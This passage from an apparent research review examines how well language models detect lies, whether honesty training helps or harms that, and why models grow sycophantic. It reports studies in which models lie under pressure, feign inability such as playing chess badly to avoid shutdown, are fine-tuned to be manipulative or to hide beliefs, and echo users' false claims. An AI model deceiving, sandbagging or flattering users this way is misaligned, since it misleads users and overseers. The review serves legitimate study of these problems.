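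That would be a serious mistake wherever most suspects are innocent. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. People do much better than usual on those interviews, so the model was probably missing useful evidence as well as being too suspicious.

### Results depend heavily on the material

Giving a model a theory of lying doesn't seem to help it much. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions about friends and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating. Each prompt set out one of seven theories of deception, and half of the runs added passages from that theory's main publications. This produced 39,200 verdicts.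 (Levine's truth-default theory was one of the seven, so he took no part in building the system or analysing its results.)

The added passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The theory described in the prompt had a large effect on bias. The models judged 88.1% of statements true with truth-default theory and 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which says that liars avoid details someone could check. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for deciding when they lacked good evidence, but did not give them better evidence.

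Even 58.8% is below the 59.4% that a judge would have scored by believing every statement, since 416 of the 700 were true. The truth-default prompt came second among the seven theories, with 57.9%, largely because it made the models inclined to believe every statement.

The material affected d′ much more than the theory did. These are combined results for the four models, without the added passages, for truth-default theory and for the theory that scored highest, which says that honest accounts contain more details and complications:

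| Material | Details and complications: lies / truths recognised | d′ | Truth-default theory: lies / truths recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 70% / 71% | 1.1 | 4% / 99.8% | 1.0 |
| Court testimony | 50% / 61% | 0.3 | 28% / 90% | 0.7 |
| Opinions about friends | 61% / 42% | 0.1 | 10% / 92% | 0.1 |
| Cheating interviews | 49% / 52% | 0.0 | 17% / 85% | 0.1 |

(The table omits the second set of cheating interviews, which contains only five lies.)

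On the cheating interviews in the table, accuracy ranged from 29% to 74% depending on the theory and on whether the models had the passages, but the models could barely tell the liars from the honest students under either theory shown here. Since 94 of the 112 students were honest, the prompts that made the models more trusting also made them more accurate.

The models did far better on hotel reviews than on anything else, but the reviews are the least trustworthy part of the evidence. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, point out that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while the fake ones came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A judge could do well by noticing differences between the two groups of writers that have nothing to do with lying. The reviews have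 also been online since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training with their labels. Barkett and colleagues think this had no measurable effect, but they didn't test it.

This makes it risky to compare o3's d′ of 1.32 with the human average of 0.20. The o3 figure comes only from these reviews, while the human average comes from hundreds of studies that mostly used other material. The four models in the 2026 test did no better than people usually do on the cheating interviews and opinions about friends, which are closer to what people face when they wonder whether someone is lying to them. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among those four and might do better.

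### Programs trained to detect lies

Researchers have also trained programs to classify text as honest or deceptive, often by counting features such as pronouns or names of places. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work. Across 3,653 classifiers and 97 datasets, average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to match a test in which half the statements are lies. For a judge with no bias, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, which is much better than people do unaided.

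That average probably overstates how well the programs would do in practice. A quarter of the reports used the flawed hotel reviews, and only 12% used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers on data from a different source, and accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average in those tests. In some studies, a program that had learned to recognise deceptive opinions did no better than chance at recognising deceptive intentions. After allowing for other differences, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 80.5% for experiments conducted online and 62% for those conducted in person.

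More advanced technology has improved lie detection surprisingly little. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical programs. Language models further trained on labelled lies were 3.5 points more accurate than the simple programs. The review covers papers found in March 2025, so its results may not hold for newer models.

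Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy at detecting lies from words has a ceiling of about 70% to 75%. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about the same level. One explanation is that the wording of a short statement often doesn't contain enough evidence. If so, honesty training could hardly improve or damage a model's performance on such statements, because even an ideal judge would have to guess much of the time. Training would be more likely to make a difference where there is evidence, such as an inconsistency between two messages or an obvious motive to lie.

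Language models' representation of what lies look like may also be one-sided. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 could usually rewrite a lie so that a trained classifier labeled it true, but could rarely rewrite a truth so that it was labeled a lie.

### Detecting lies told by models

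Large models score much higher when the lies come from models. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues in August 2026, studied lie detection among models whose weights are public. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. As in the MASK benchmark, they compared each model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. In one setting the model played a spokesman with a scandal to hide, and in another it played a chess program whose instructions said it would be shut down if it played too well.

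They then asked models whether the transcripts contained lies. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Google's smaller Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and how the question was worded. The smallest models were close to chance.

A near-perfect score here doesn't mean Qwen3-235B could catch a human con artist. The models could often check a claim against facts they already knew, and some transcripts also included a reason the speaker might lie. In one set of debates, the transcript began with explicit instructions for the speaker to lie. Someone judging whether a stranger is lying about liking a friend has no comparable evidence.

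The models did better when the researchers asked "Did the AI in this conversation lie?" than when they asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues think that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about itself, and that some models repeat their lies when challenged in conversation. But in the simplest versions of the two questions, the third-person version let the model explain its view and give a score from 1 to 100, while the self-report version asked for a single letter. The extra room to reason may account for some of the gap.

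A model may sometimes be unable to report what it did. In one experiment, researchers used examples to teach models that a star marks the right answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. A model that picked the starred answer might defend it with a plausible argument that never mentioned the star. The process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the star's influence on the choice, so the explanation may not be a lie, even though it looks like one. Someone else reading the transcript could see the star and infer that it influenced the answer.

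### Training models to detect lies

Hopkins and colleagues also trained Gemma models to answer the question "Did you lie?" On the types of lies they had trained on, the average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on more varied lies didn't help the models recognise new ones.

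When training on one kind of lie helped detect another, the two were superficially similar. Training detectors on cases where a model falsely claimed it couldn't handle pictures made of text characters helped them detect models that pretended to be bad at chess. Training on factual lies didn't help them detect deception in role-play. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize false claims of inability rather than deception in general.

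This is some reason to doubt that honesty training would greatly improve lie detection as a side effect, since even direct practice at detection mostly helped with familiar lies. The evidence is weak, though, because the detection training was unusually narrow. The models learned to produce one letter and never had to explain an answer, while some honesty training changes a model's behavior across many kinds of tasks.

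### Do more honest models detect lies better?

The study offers some tempting support for the idea that honesty helps. These are the shares of examples in which four of the models lied:

| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-80B | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.7% |

Qwen3-235B lied least often and detected lies almost perfectly. But it is also the largest of the four models, and larger models in the study generally lied less and detected lies better. Larger models can recall more facts and follow complicated transcripts more easily, which would help them catch lies regardless of their own honesty. Size could therefore explain any link between honesty and detection.

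OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models could help separate these explanations, because the larger one lied much more. If honesty matters more than size, the smaller model should be the better detector. But both would need to judge the same transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues had models assess their own lies, so a model that told clumsier lies may have had an easier test.

### Deciding what counts as a model's lie

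All of these scores depend on the researchers knowing which statements are lies. With human speakers, they can tell volunteers to lie and assume that they did. But Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of reports instead inferred which statements were lies from other information, such as court rulings or readers' impressions. The court testimony that Markowitz and Levine used has this weakness, so the models' scores on it partly measure agreement with the courts.

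Telling lies from truths is even harder when the speaker is a model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why a false statement from a model may not be a deliberate attempt to deceive. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may want to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Watching how the dog behaves when its owner is sceptical would help to distinguish the two. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be trying to mislead them, or it may just have learned to give wrong answers when it sees that name.

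Smith and colleagues also argue that a model playing a dishonest spokesman may be following an instruction to act, without intending to fool anyone. They add that a prompt can change what the model takes to be true, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may still be sincere. Cooney and colleagues argue that such doubts about models' beliefs make both the successes and the failures of earlier lie detectors hard to interpret.

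Hopkins and colleagues ran into these problems too. When they used GPT-5 to review their original labels, it changed about a quarter of them. In cases where a model seemed to favor its own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable. GPT-5's verdicts matched a human annotator's in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of lie, but the annotator checked only about ten examples of most types. Qwen3-235B's score of 0.98 therefore shows that it agreed very closely with the labels this procedure produced, many of which may be wrong.

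The labels also don't quite match the usual definition of lying. GPT-5's instructions were to look for statements that conflicted with the evidence and not to infer intent. The instructions also excluded honest mistakes, but a judge that isn't allowed to infer intent will sometimes struggle to tell a mistake from a lie.

### Honesty training, or something else?

None of these studies tested the same model before and after honesty training, so they can't show how that training affects lie detection. They do show that other factors can produce differences that are easy to mistake for effects of honesty training.

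The evidence is strongest for the prompt, because researchers can change it while keeping the model the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5% of the hotel reviews true with the neutral prompt and 29% after the warning about deception. A researcher who used only one of these prompts might have called the model credulous or cynical, depending on the prompt.

Reasoning seems to make some models less trusting, but companies change many things when they build a new model, possibly including its honesty training. Size also appears to help models detect other models' lies, but developers may train larger models differently.

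The few comparisons between honesty and trust give mixed results. On the MASK benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less often than nine other leading models. It was also the least trusting of the six models in the table when judging hotel reviews, though it should have been one of the most trusting if honesty made models gullible. But its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was both the most trusting and the most accurate of the four models in Markowitz and Levine's 2026 test. Its trust probably helped its accuracy, since most of the statements were true.

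A proper test would compare two copies of one model, only one of them trained to be honest, and would need to be much larger than the hotel review study. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 lies and as many truths to have a good chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.2, which is about the average d′ for humans. They would need somewhat fewer if the two copies tend to make the same mistakes. The statements should also come from strangers, because the trained model could score better on its own statements just by admitting its lies more often.

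## Does a model trained not to lie still understand lying?

Nobody seems to have published the experiment just described, in which copies of one model with and without honesty training judge other speakers' statements.

Two studies come close to answering this question. In one, Anthropic's 2025 work on dishonest models, described earlier, a judge with honesty training did best, but the training may only have made it more likely to report information it already had.

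*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a benchmark called KnownLieBench. A model plays a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not give a customer what he is owed, such as a refund to his card. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and only the cases it gets right count towards its score. It then talks to the customer, and another model records whether it lied and whether the customer caught the lie. Fine-tuning for honesty made models lie less under this pressure. But the same model always played the customer, so the results can't show whether honesty training makes a model easier to lie to.

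Researchers could run the missing experiment by swapping the roles. A fixed model would play the agent, and copies of a model with and without honesty training would take turns as the customer. The company is right to refuse in 48 of the benchmark's 112 cases, so researchers could count false accusations as well as missed lies. The customer can also look up the company's written policy, which would help researchers tell whether a copy missed a lie because it didn't check the policy or because it misread it.

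KnownLieBench also provides some evidence that training can change how well a model lies separately from how often it lies. After the researchers fine-tuned models using grades for deception, the models' lies succeeded more often in conversations where they had no incentive to lie, but the models didn't lie significantly more often in conversations where they had an incentive. Models presumably tell few lies when they have no reason to, so the first result may rest on few cases.

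### The argument for harm and the reply

Without a direct test, the case that honesty training makes models worse at detecting lies depends on an argument with two premises:

1. Detecting lies requires an understanding of how liars speak and plan.
2. Honesty training erodes that understanding.

Honesty training will make a model worse at detecting lies if detection depends on the ability to construct lies and the training weakens that ability. Detection may depend on it because a good way to test a suspicious story is to ask what a liar in the speaker's position would say. The training may weaken it because a model may use some of the same internal mechanisms to write a lie and to recognise one, so weakening those mechanisms to stop the model lying would also damage recognition.

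One reply is that training changes what a model does much more than what it represents internally, so a model can stop lying and still represent how lying works. If so, the second premise is false. Another reply is that a model trained to attend to whether statements are true will detect contradictions more quickly. This could be true even if both premises are true. Honesty training would then both help and hurt the model's ability to detect deception, and only measurement could show which effect is larger.

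### Are models that deceive well better at detecting deception?

Social-deduction games give some evidence on the first premise. In Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. Researchers can have the same model play both sides. If deceiving and detecting deception depend on the same understanding, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other, as people are in some of the studies described earlier.

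*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game Mafia to four players and a single vote. During the night, a mafioso kills one of two villagers and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The next day, the three remaining players hold two rounds of discussion and vote on whom to arrest. The detective and the mafioso usually accuse each other, so the villager has to decide which of them is lying. A villager who guessed would win about half the time.

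Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicts the results well:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the mafioso's chance of winning, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The variable m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's skill at detection. If v is 0, p is always 50%. If d is one point higher than m, the mafioso wins 27% of the time when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2.

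But v is not quite skill at detecting lies. If the mafioso is one point better than the detective, the villager with a v of 2 loses 88% of the time and the villager with a v of 1 only 73%. So v measures how strongly a villager responds to the more convincing speaker, who may be the liar. The share of games won is easier to interpret. Each model played 500 games in each role, with the same five models taking turns to fill the other two roles:

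| Model | Games won as mafioso | Games won as villager |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.63, so better deceivers tended to be better detectors. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.90. General ability could also explain much of the link, since the three smallest models (Mistral, Qwen and Llama) are weak in both roles. Without them the correlation is 0.53, and seven models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

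Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest exception, ranking third at deceiving and last at detecting deception. In one game that Costa and Vicente reproduce, it played the villager and heard the detective correctly accuse the mafioso. It found the accusation suspiciously bold for so early in the game and voted to arrest the detective. If that game is typical, its problem was doubting an honest speaker, not gullibility in the usual sense.

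The scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced their detailed prompt with a very short one, models' new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the old ones. A model's deception score under one prompt therefore predicted its deception score under the other no better than it predicted its detection score.

Other games show little sign of a link between skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games of *Among Us*, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. They rated each model separately as impostor and as crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. Reasoning models were much better impostors than other models but no better as crewmates. In 400 separate games between two models, the larger, Llama 3.3, did better as impostor and the smaller, Phi-4, did better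 as crewmate.

The game's rules may explain part of this pattern. An impostor is half of its team, while a crewmate is a fifth, so a single model's skill affects the result less when it plays a crewmate. Crewmate ratings would therefore tend to be closer together even if models differed as much in detection as in deception. Crewmates can also win by finishing their assigned tasks, without identifying an impostor.

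In *The Traitors*, a simulation with three models, GPT-4o was better at deceiving other players but also more vulnerable to their falsehoods. Each model had only ten runs, so this is weak evidence.

### Winning without detecting

Results like these are hard to interpret because a model can win a deception game without detecting deception or deceiving anyone. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on Werewolf played the villagers, including the Seer, who can secretly inspect other players. The other villagers repeated the Seer's speech word for word and voted out a werewolf. Copying the best-informed player is a sensible way to win, but it doesn't involve judging anyone's honesty.

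Deception scores have the same weakness. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that their deception rarely helped them win. An impostor's wins may therefore reflect good planning more than good lying. To separate the two, Mirakhor (2026) designed a benchmark in which players report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, which shows whether a speech changed anyone's mind.

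Treating everything a werewolf says as a lie can also be a mistake. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,404 public statements from Chinese games of Werewolf. Five language models judged a sample of them and were right 61% to 70% of the time. But nobody had checked whether any of the statements were true, and Cui and colleagues present their findings as evidence about how players in different roles talk. A judge could identify werewolves from how they talk about the game, even when everything they said was true.

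*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models produce and detect deception, separately, in 100 games. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When models accused one another, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only 52%. They improved during the game, as suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to over 60% while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that language models deceive convincingly but are weak at detecting deception.

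*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) probably has the design most relevant to honesty training. At the start of each mission, players choose whether to cooperate or secretly sabotage the group. This lets researchers score each model separately on how often it chooses to deceive, how well it deceives, and how accurately it accuses others. All 12 models were willing to lie. With enough models, researchers could use these scores to check whether models that seldom choose to deceive are worse at spotting deception by others.

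The games are some evidence against a tight link between deceiving well and detecting deception well, because several models are much better at one than at the other. They don't refute the first premise, since a model might understand lies without lying well. They also compare different models, so they can't show how detection would change if training made a particular model a worse liar.

### Making the truth sound like a lie

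The most suggestive evidence for the second premise comes from the rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section. They gave people and Llama 3.3 short accounts of personal experiences, some truthful and some deceptive, and asked them to rewrite each one so that a trained classifier would change its verdict. The rewritten version had to keep the original meaning. Both had up to ten attempts at each account and saw the classifier's verdict after every attempt. These are the shares of accounts for which they succeeded:

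| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a truthful account sound deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a deceptive account sound truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |

People were equally good at making lies sound true and making true statements sound deceptive. Llama was much better than people at the first task but almost completely failed at the second. Pfründer and colleagues infer that it lacks a statistical representation of deceptive language.

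They suggest that one possible cause is alignment training, which rewards models for being helpful, honest and harmless. In practice, developers often treat honesty as factual accuracy, so a model might learn that deception means saying false things rather than trying to create a false belief. Such a model would struggle to make a true story sound deceptive without changing the facts.

The experiment can't test this explanation because it didn't include a version of Llama without alignment training. Llama might never have learned what deceptive accounts look like, in which case honesty training couldn't have weakened its ability to recognize them. The main results also come from a single model, prompted without examples and compared with a single classifier.

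Llama's writing style could also explain some of the difference. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the accounts, with no mention of deception, the classifier labeled 35.4% of the deceptive ones truthful after a single attempt. The classifier apparently tends to classify Llama's prose as truthful. Llama had to overcome this effect of its own style to make a true account sound deceptive, while people writing in their own words presumably didn't.

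Asking Llama to make deceptive accounts sound truthful raised its first-attempt success rate to 53.8%, which Pfründer and colleagues take as a sign that it was trying to do the task. But when Llama was asked to make truthful accounts sound deceptive, its first-attempt success rate was 0%, compared with 0.8% for plain paraphrasing. That result doesn't show whether Llama tried and failed or did little more than paraphrase.

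Even if Llama doesn't know how to make the truth sound deceptive, it might still be able to detect lies. The experiment didn't test detection, and a judge who knows what truthful accounts look like can notice when a story doesn't resemble one. Llama seems to know something about what truthful accounts look like, since asking it to sound truthful helped. The human participants succeeded at both rewriting tasks about half the time, yet people judge strangers' honesty only slightly better than chance, so being able to imitate signs of deception evidently doesn't guarantee being able to detect it.

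### What models represent about deception

Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that ordinary assistant models represent deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Phi-4's internal activity as it processed honest and dishonest examples unrelated to the game Among Us. One of these probes, applied to Among Us, had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. However, each impostor's prompt stated its role, so the probe may partly have detected the assigned role rather than deception.

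They also examined individual patterns, called features, in the internal activity of Llama 3.3, the model that failed to make truths sound deceptive. A feature that an automated system had labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.85. So Llama 3.3 has some internal representation of deceiving, but that is different from knowing what wording makes a personal story sound invented.

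Another feature, labelled as representing contexts that involve deception or questions about truthfulness, had an AUROC of 0.18, which means it was usually more active in the honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may reflect analysing deception rather than committing it. If so, the model represents the two at least partly separately, and training could suppress deceiving without affecting the analysis of deception. But this is a guess about one of ten features, and it relies on a label written by a program.

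Research on other kinds of training also suggests that training changes a model's behavior more easily than its internal representations. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) examined models that became less honest after fine-tuning and invented answers to questions they couldn't answer. Their internal activity still showed which questions they couldn't answer, and only 60 small updates to their weights largely restored their honesty. The fine-tuning had damaged their ability to express this knowledge without destroying the knowledge itself.

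The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues deliberately built to hide their beliefs also show that training can change what a model says without changing what it believes, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Both studies made models less honest. It seems likely that training models to be more honest can also leave their beliefs unchanged, but neither study tested this. Knowing the right answer to a question is also simpler than understanding how a swindler plans.

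### Blurring the line between self and other

One kind of honesty training seems especially likely to damage a model's understanding of liars. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) trained models to represent themselves and other people more alike. The idea comes from research on empathy, which has found more overlap between representations of self and other in the brains of unusually altruistic people. A model that processes "Bob" much as it processes "you" should be no more inclined to mislead Bob than to mislead itself.

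The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in who wanted to steal something, the model or a burglar called Bob. They then adjusted the model so that its internal activity was more similar for the two sentences in each pair. They tested the adjusted model with a scenario in which one room contained a cheap object and another an expensive one. The model and Bob both wanted to steal the expensive object, and Bob asked the model where it was. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed Bob to the wrong room.

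This could make models worse at detecting lies, because a listener has to keep track of what the speaker knows and wants, and a liar's knowledge and aims usually differ from the listener's. So Carauleanu and colleagues also asked the models where Bob thinks an object is, after the model has found it in one room and Bob has mentioned seeing the same kind of object in another. Before the training, all three models answered correctly every time.

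| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after | Correct about Bob's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

The training sharply reduced deception, whereas telling the models to be honest had made almost no difference. The trained models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own almost every time. General performance on a standard conversation test stayed the same for Mistral and fell slightly for the other two models.

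It is less clear that the models became honest. Every honest answer in the deception tests named the room with the valuable object, so a model could have done well by learning to name that room whoever was asking. The question about Bob's belief helps to rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because its correct answer was the other room. Vaiana, replying to a critic on the forum LessWrong, defends the limited claim that the training makes a model much less deceptive than it was before. He says the researchers never claimed that it works better than other methods.

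The small decline in CalmeRys might be an early sign of damage. The difference between its representations of itself and Bob fell by nearly half, compared with about a quarter in Mistral, and it was the only model that got worse at the belief question. But it may instead have become slightly more likely to name the room with the valuable object, and a comparison between so few models can't show which explanation is right.

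The belief question is also much easier than detecting a lie. The researchers used only one story, changing the rooms and objects. In it, Bob is a friend who tells the truth, and the story says which room he explored, so a model can answer correctly without thinking about his motives. A harder version would have Bob lie about what he saw to keep the object, and ask the model what he really believes and why he said otherwise. If the training does make models treat other people as they treat themselves, the harm should appear in this version.

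### Training models to be manipulative

If honesty training weakens a model's understanding of lies, training that makes a model lie more might strengthen it. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, described earlier, did not test this. The study made models lie more by fine-tuning them for narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism on extreme answers to personality questionnaires, in one case only 36 of them. But in its deception task, the model always sent the message and never had to decide whether to believe one, and none of the other tests measured lie detection.

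The closest measure was a questionnaire on cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise and understand other people's emotions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original models' self-ratings averaged 3.62. The average was 4.16 for models trained to be narcissistic, 3.84 for those trained to be psychopathic, and 3.63 for those trained to be Machiavellian. The trained models scored lower than the originals on sharing other people's feelings.

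These models scored as more willing to deceive and no less insightful about others, but the scores come from the models' own descriptions of themselves. A model that has learned to act like a narcissist will naturally claim to read people well, whether or not it does.

The researchers also trained "light" versions, which gave the opposite answers to the same questionnaires. For each of seven base models, they have manipulative copies, unusually agreeable copies and the original. Testing how well all of these distinguish other people's lies from truths would come close to the missing experiment, although training a model to be agreeable is not the same as training it to be honest.

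### Expecting honesty and noticing contradictions

A model could understand lies and still fail to suspect them. Honesty training might cause this if models assume that other speakers are like themselves. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports that models make a similar assumption when they infer a negotiating partner's priorities. When the researchers kept the transcript the same and changed only the model's own private priorities, its answers about the partner shifted towards those priorities. It identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when the two had the same priorities, but only 51.6% of the time when their priorities were opposed.

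If models project honesty in the same way, honesty training would shift their response bias towards belief, which developers could partly correct with a warning in the prompt. But projecting honesty goes further than projecting priorities, and nobody has shown that models do it. In the direct test with people, honest people were no more inclined to believe others than frequent liars were.

There is also little evidence that honesty training helps models notice contradictions. OpenAI's models became better at naming their own misbehavior after confession training, possibly because they searched more thoroughly for mistakes. A habit of checking their own work might carry over to checking other people's claims, but the study didn't test that.

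Any such benefit would also depend on the lie. A model that checks claims carefully could catch an agent who invents a rule about opened packages, because the written policy contradicts the rule. Checking would help much less against a stranger who tells a consistent false story about his own life, since there may be nothing to compare it with. If honesty training does make models check more, an honesty-trained model playing the customer in KnownLieBench should look up the policy more often than a model without that training, and catch more lies as a result.

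## Why models accept false premises and agree with mistaken users

A user can hide a lie inside a request to a chatbot, such as "My mother has already approved the transfer, so which form do I need?" A model that just names the form has accepted the lie. Most users who build a false assumption into a question are mistaken rather than lying, but research on how models treat mistaken users helps explain why models might go along with liars too.

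### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a user writes, "I'm preparing a talk for my daughter's school. Why did Einstein have to wait until 1921 to win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" Einstein won that prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect, not for relativity. The model replies that the committee was slow to accept such a radical theory, without mentioning the mistake.

The model may accept the false premise because it doesn't know what the prize was for. It may know but never compare the question with its knowledge, because the user asked it to explain the premise, not to check it. Or it may notice the mistake and play along to avoid contradicting the user. In the first two cases, the model fails to detect the mistake. In the third, it is dishonest because it says something it doesn't believe.

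Two follow-up questions, each in a new conversation, can help tell these causes apart. If the model answers "relativity" when asked what Einstein won the prize for, it didn't know. If it answers correctly, the researcher can repeat the original question but say that it comes from a stranger's quiz. A model that doesn't check will probably explain the delay again, while one that was sparing the user's feelings should point out the mistake, because the mistake is no longer the user's.

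Honesty training should help most when a model notices a user's mistake but agrees anyway. It can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and nobody has shown that it makes models check users' claims more often.

### How rewarding approval teaches agreement

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user instead of saying what it would otherwise say is true. The usual explanation is training on human ratings (RLHF). In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 work as finding that people and the models that predict their ratings often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

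Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. Their formula for the trained model implies that

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average weight of replies that agree with the user's false belief, and m₀ is the average for replies that don't. A reply's weight is e^(βr), where r is its predicted rating and β is how hard the training pushes towards high ratings.

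If agreeing replies have three times the average weight of the others, a model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time will then agree 43% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 3%. Rewarding approval therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure. Because the weights grow exponentially with ratings, a few agreeing replies with very high ratings can also increase sycophancy even if correcting replies get better ratings on average.

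The models that predict ratings are often sycophantic themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where they had preferred the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong one, they switched to it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Attempts to remove this bias from the models' internal activity had inconsistent effects. In one model the switching rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, while in another it rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on a different set.

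The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints that the model uncritically echoed users' feelings. OpenAI explained that training had put too much weight on short-term signals of what users liked (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia). It later concluded that problems with a model's personality "should be launch blocking" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

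### Sycophancy before training on approval

Approval may not be the main cause, however. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training, measuring how often they abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after training on example replies alone was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

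A later stage of training sometimes had a larger effect. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training, and 93.5% of the time after a further stage in which developers rewarded answers that passed automatic checks for correctness.

These results don't rule out an indirect role for approval. Some example replies may have come from assistants that had already learned to please people. Commercial developers may also rely more on users' ratings than the developers of these models did.

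*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviors. One is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues found this in every base model (one with only pre-training) they tested, and these models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The other behavior is backing down after an objection, such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training backed down more often than its base model.

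Counting changed answers can hide how much a claim influences a model, because a confident model needs a bigger push before it switches. Yao and colleagues therefore measure two quantities:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

For example, one model might give its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, a gap of about 2.1. Another might give them 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. If a user's claim pushes both models 2.5 toward the suggested answer, only the less confident model switches. Further training generally made the models more confident, so a released model can change its answer less often than its base model even if users' claims influence it just as much.

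When the user's objection named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up answers they were more confident in nearly as often as those they were less confident in. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

### How often models challenge false premises

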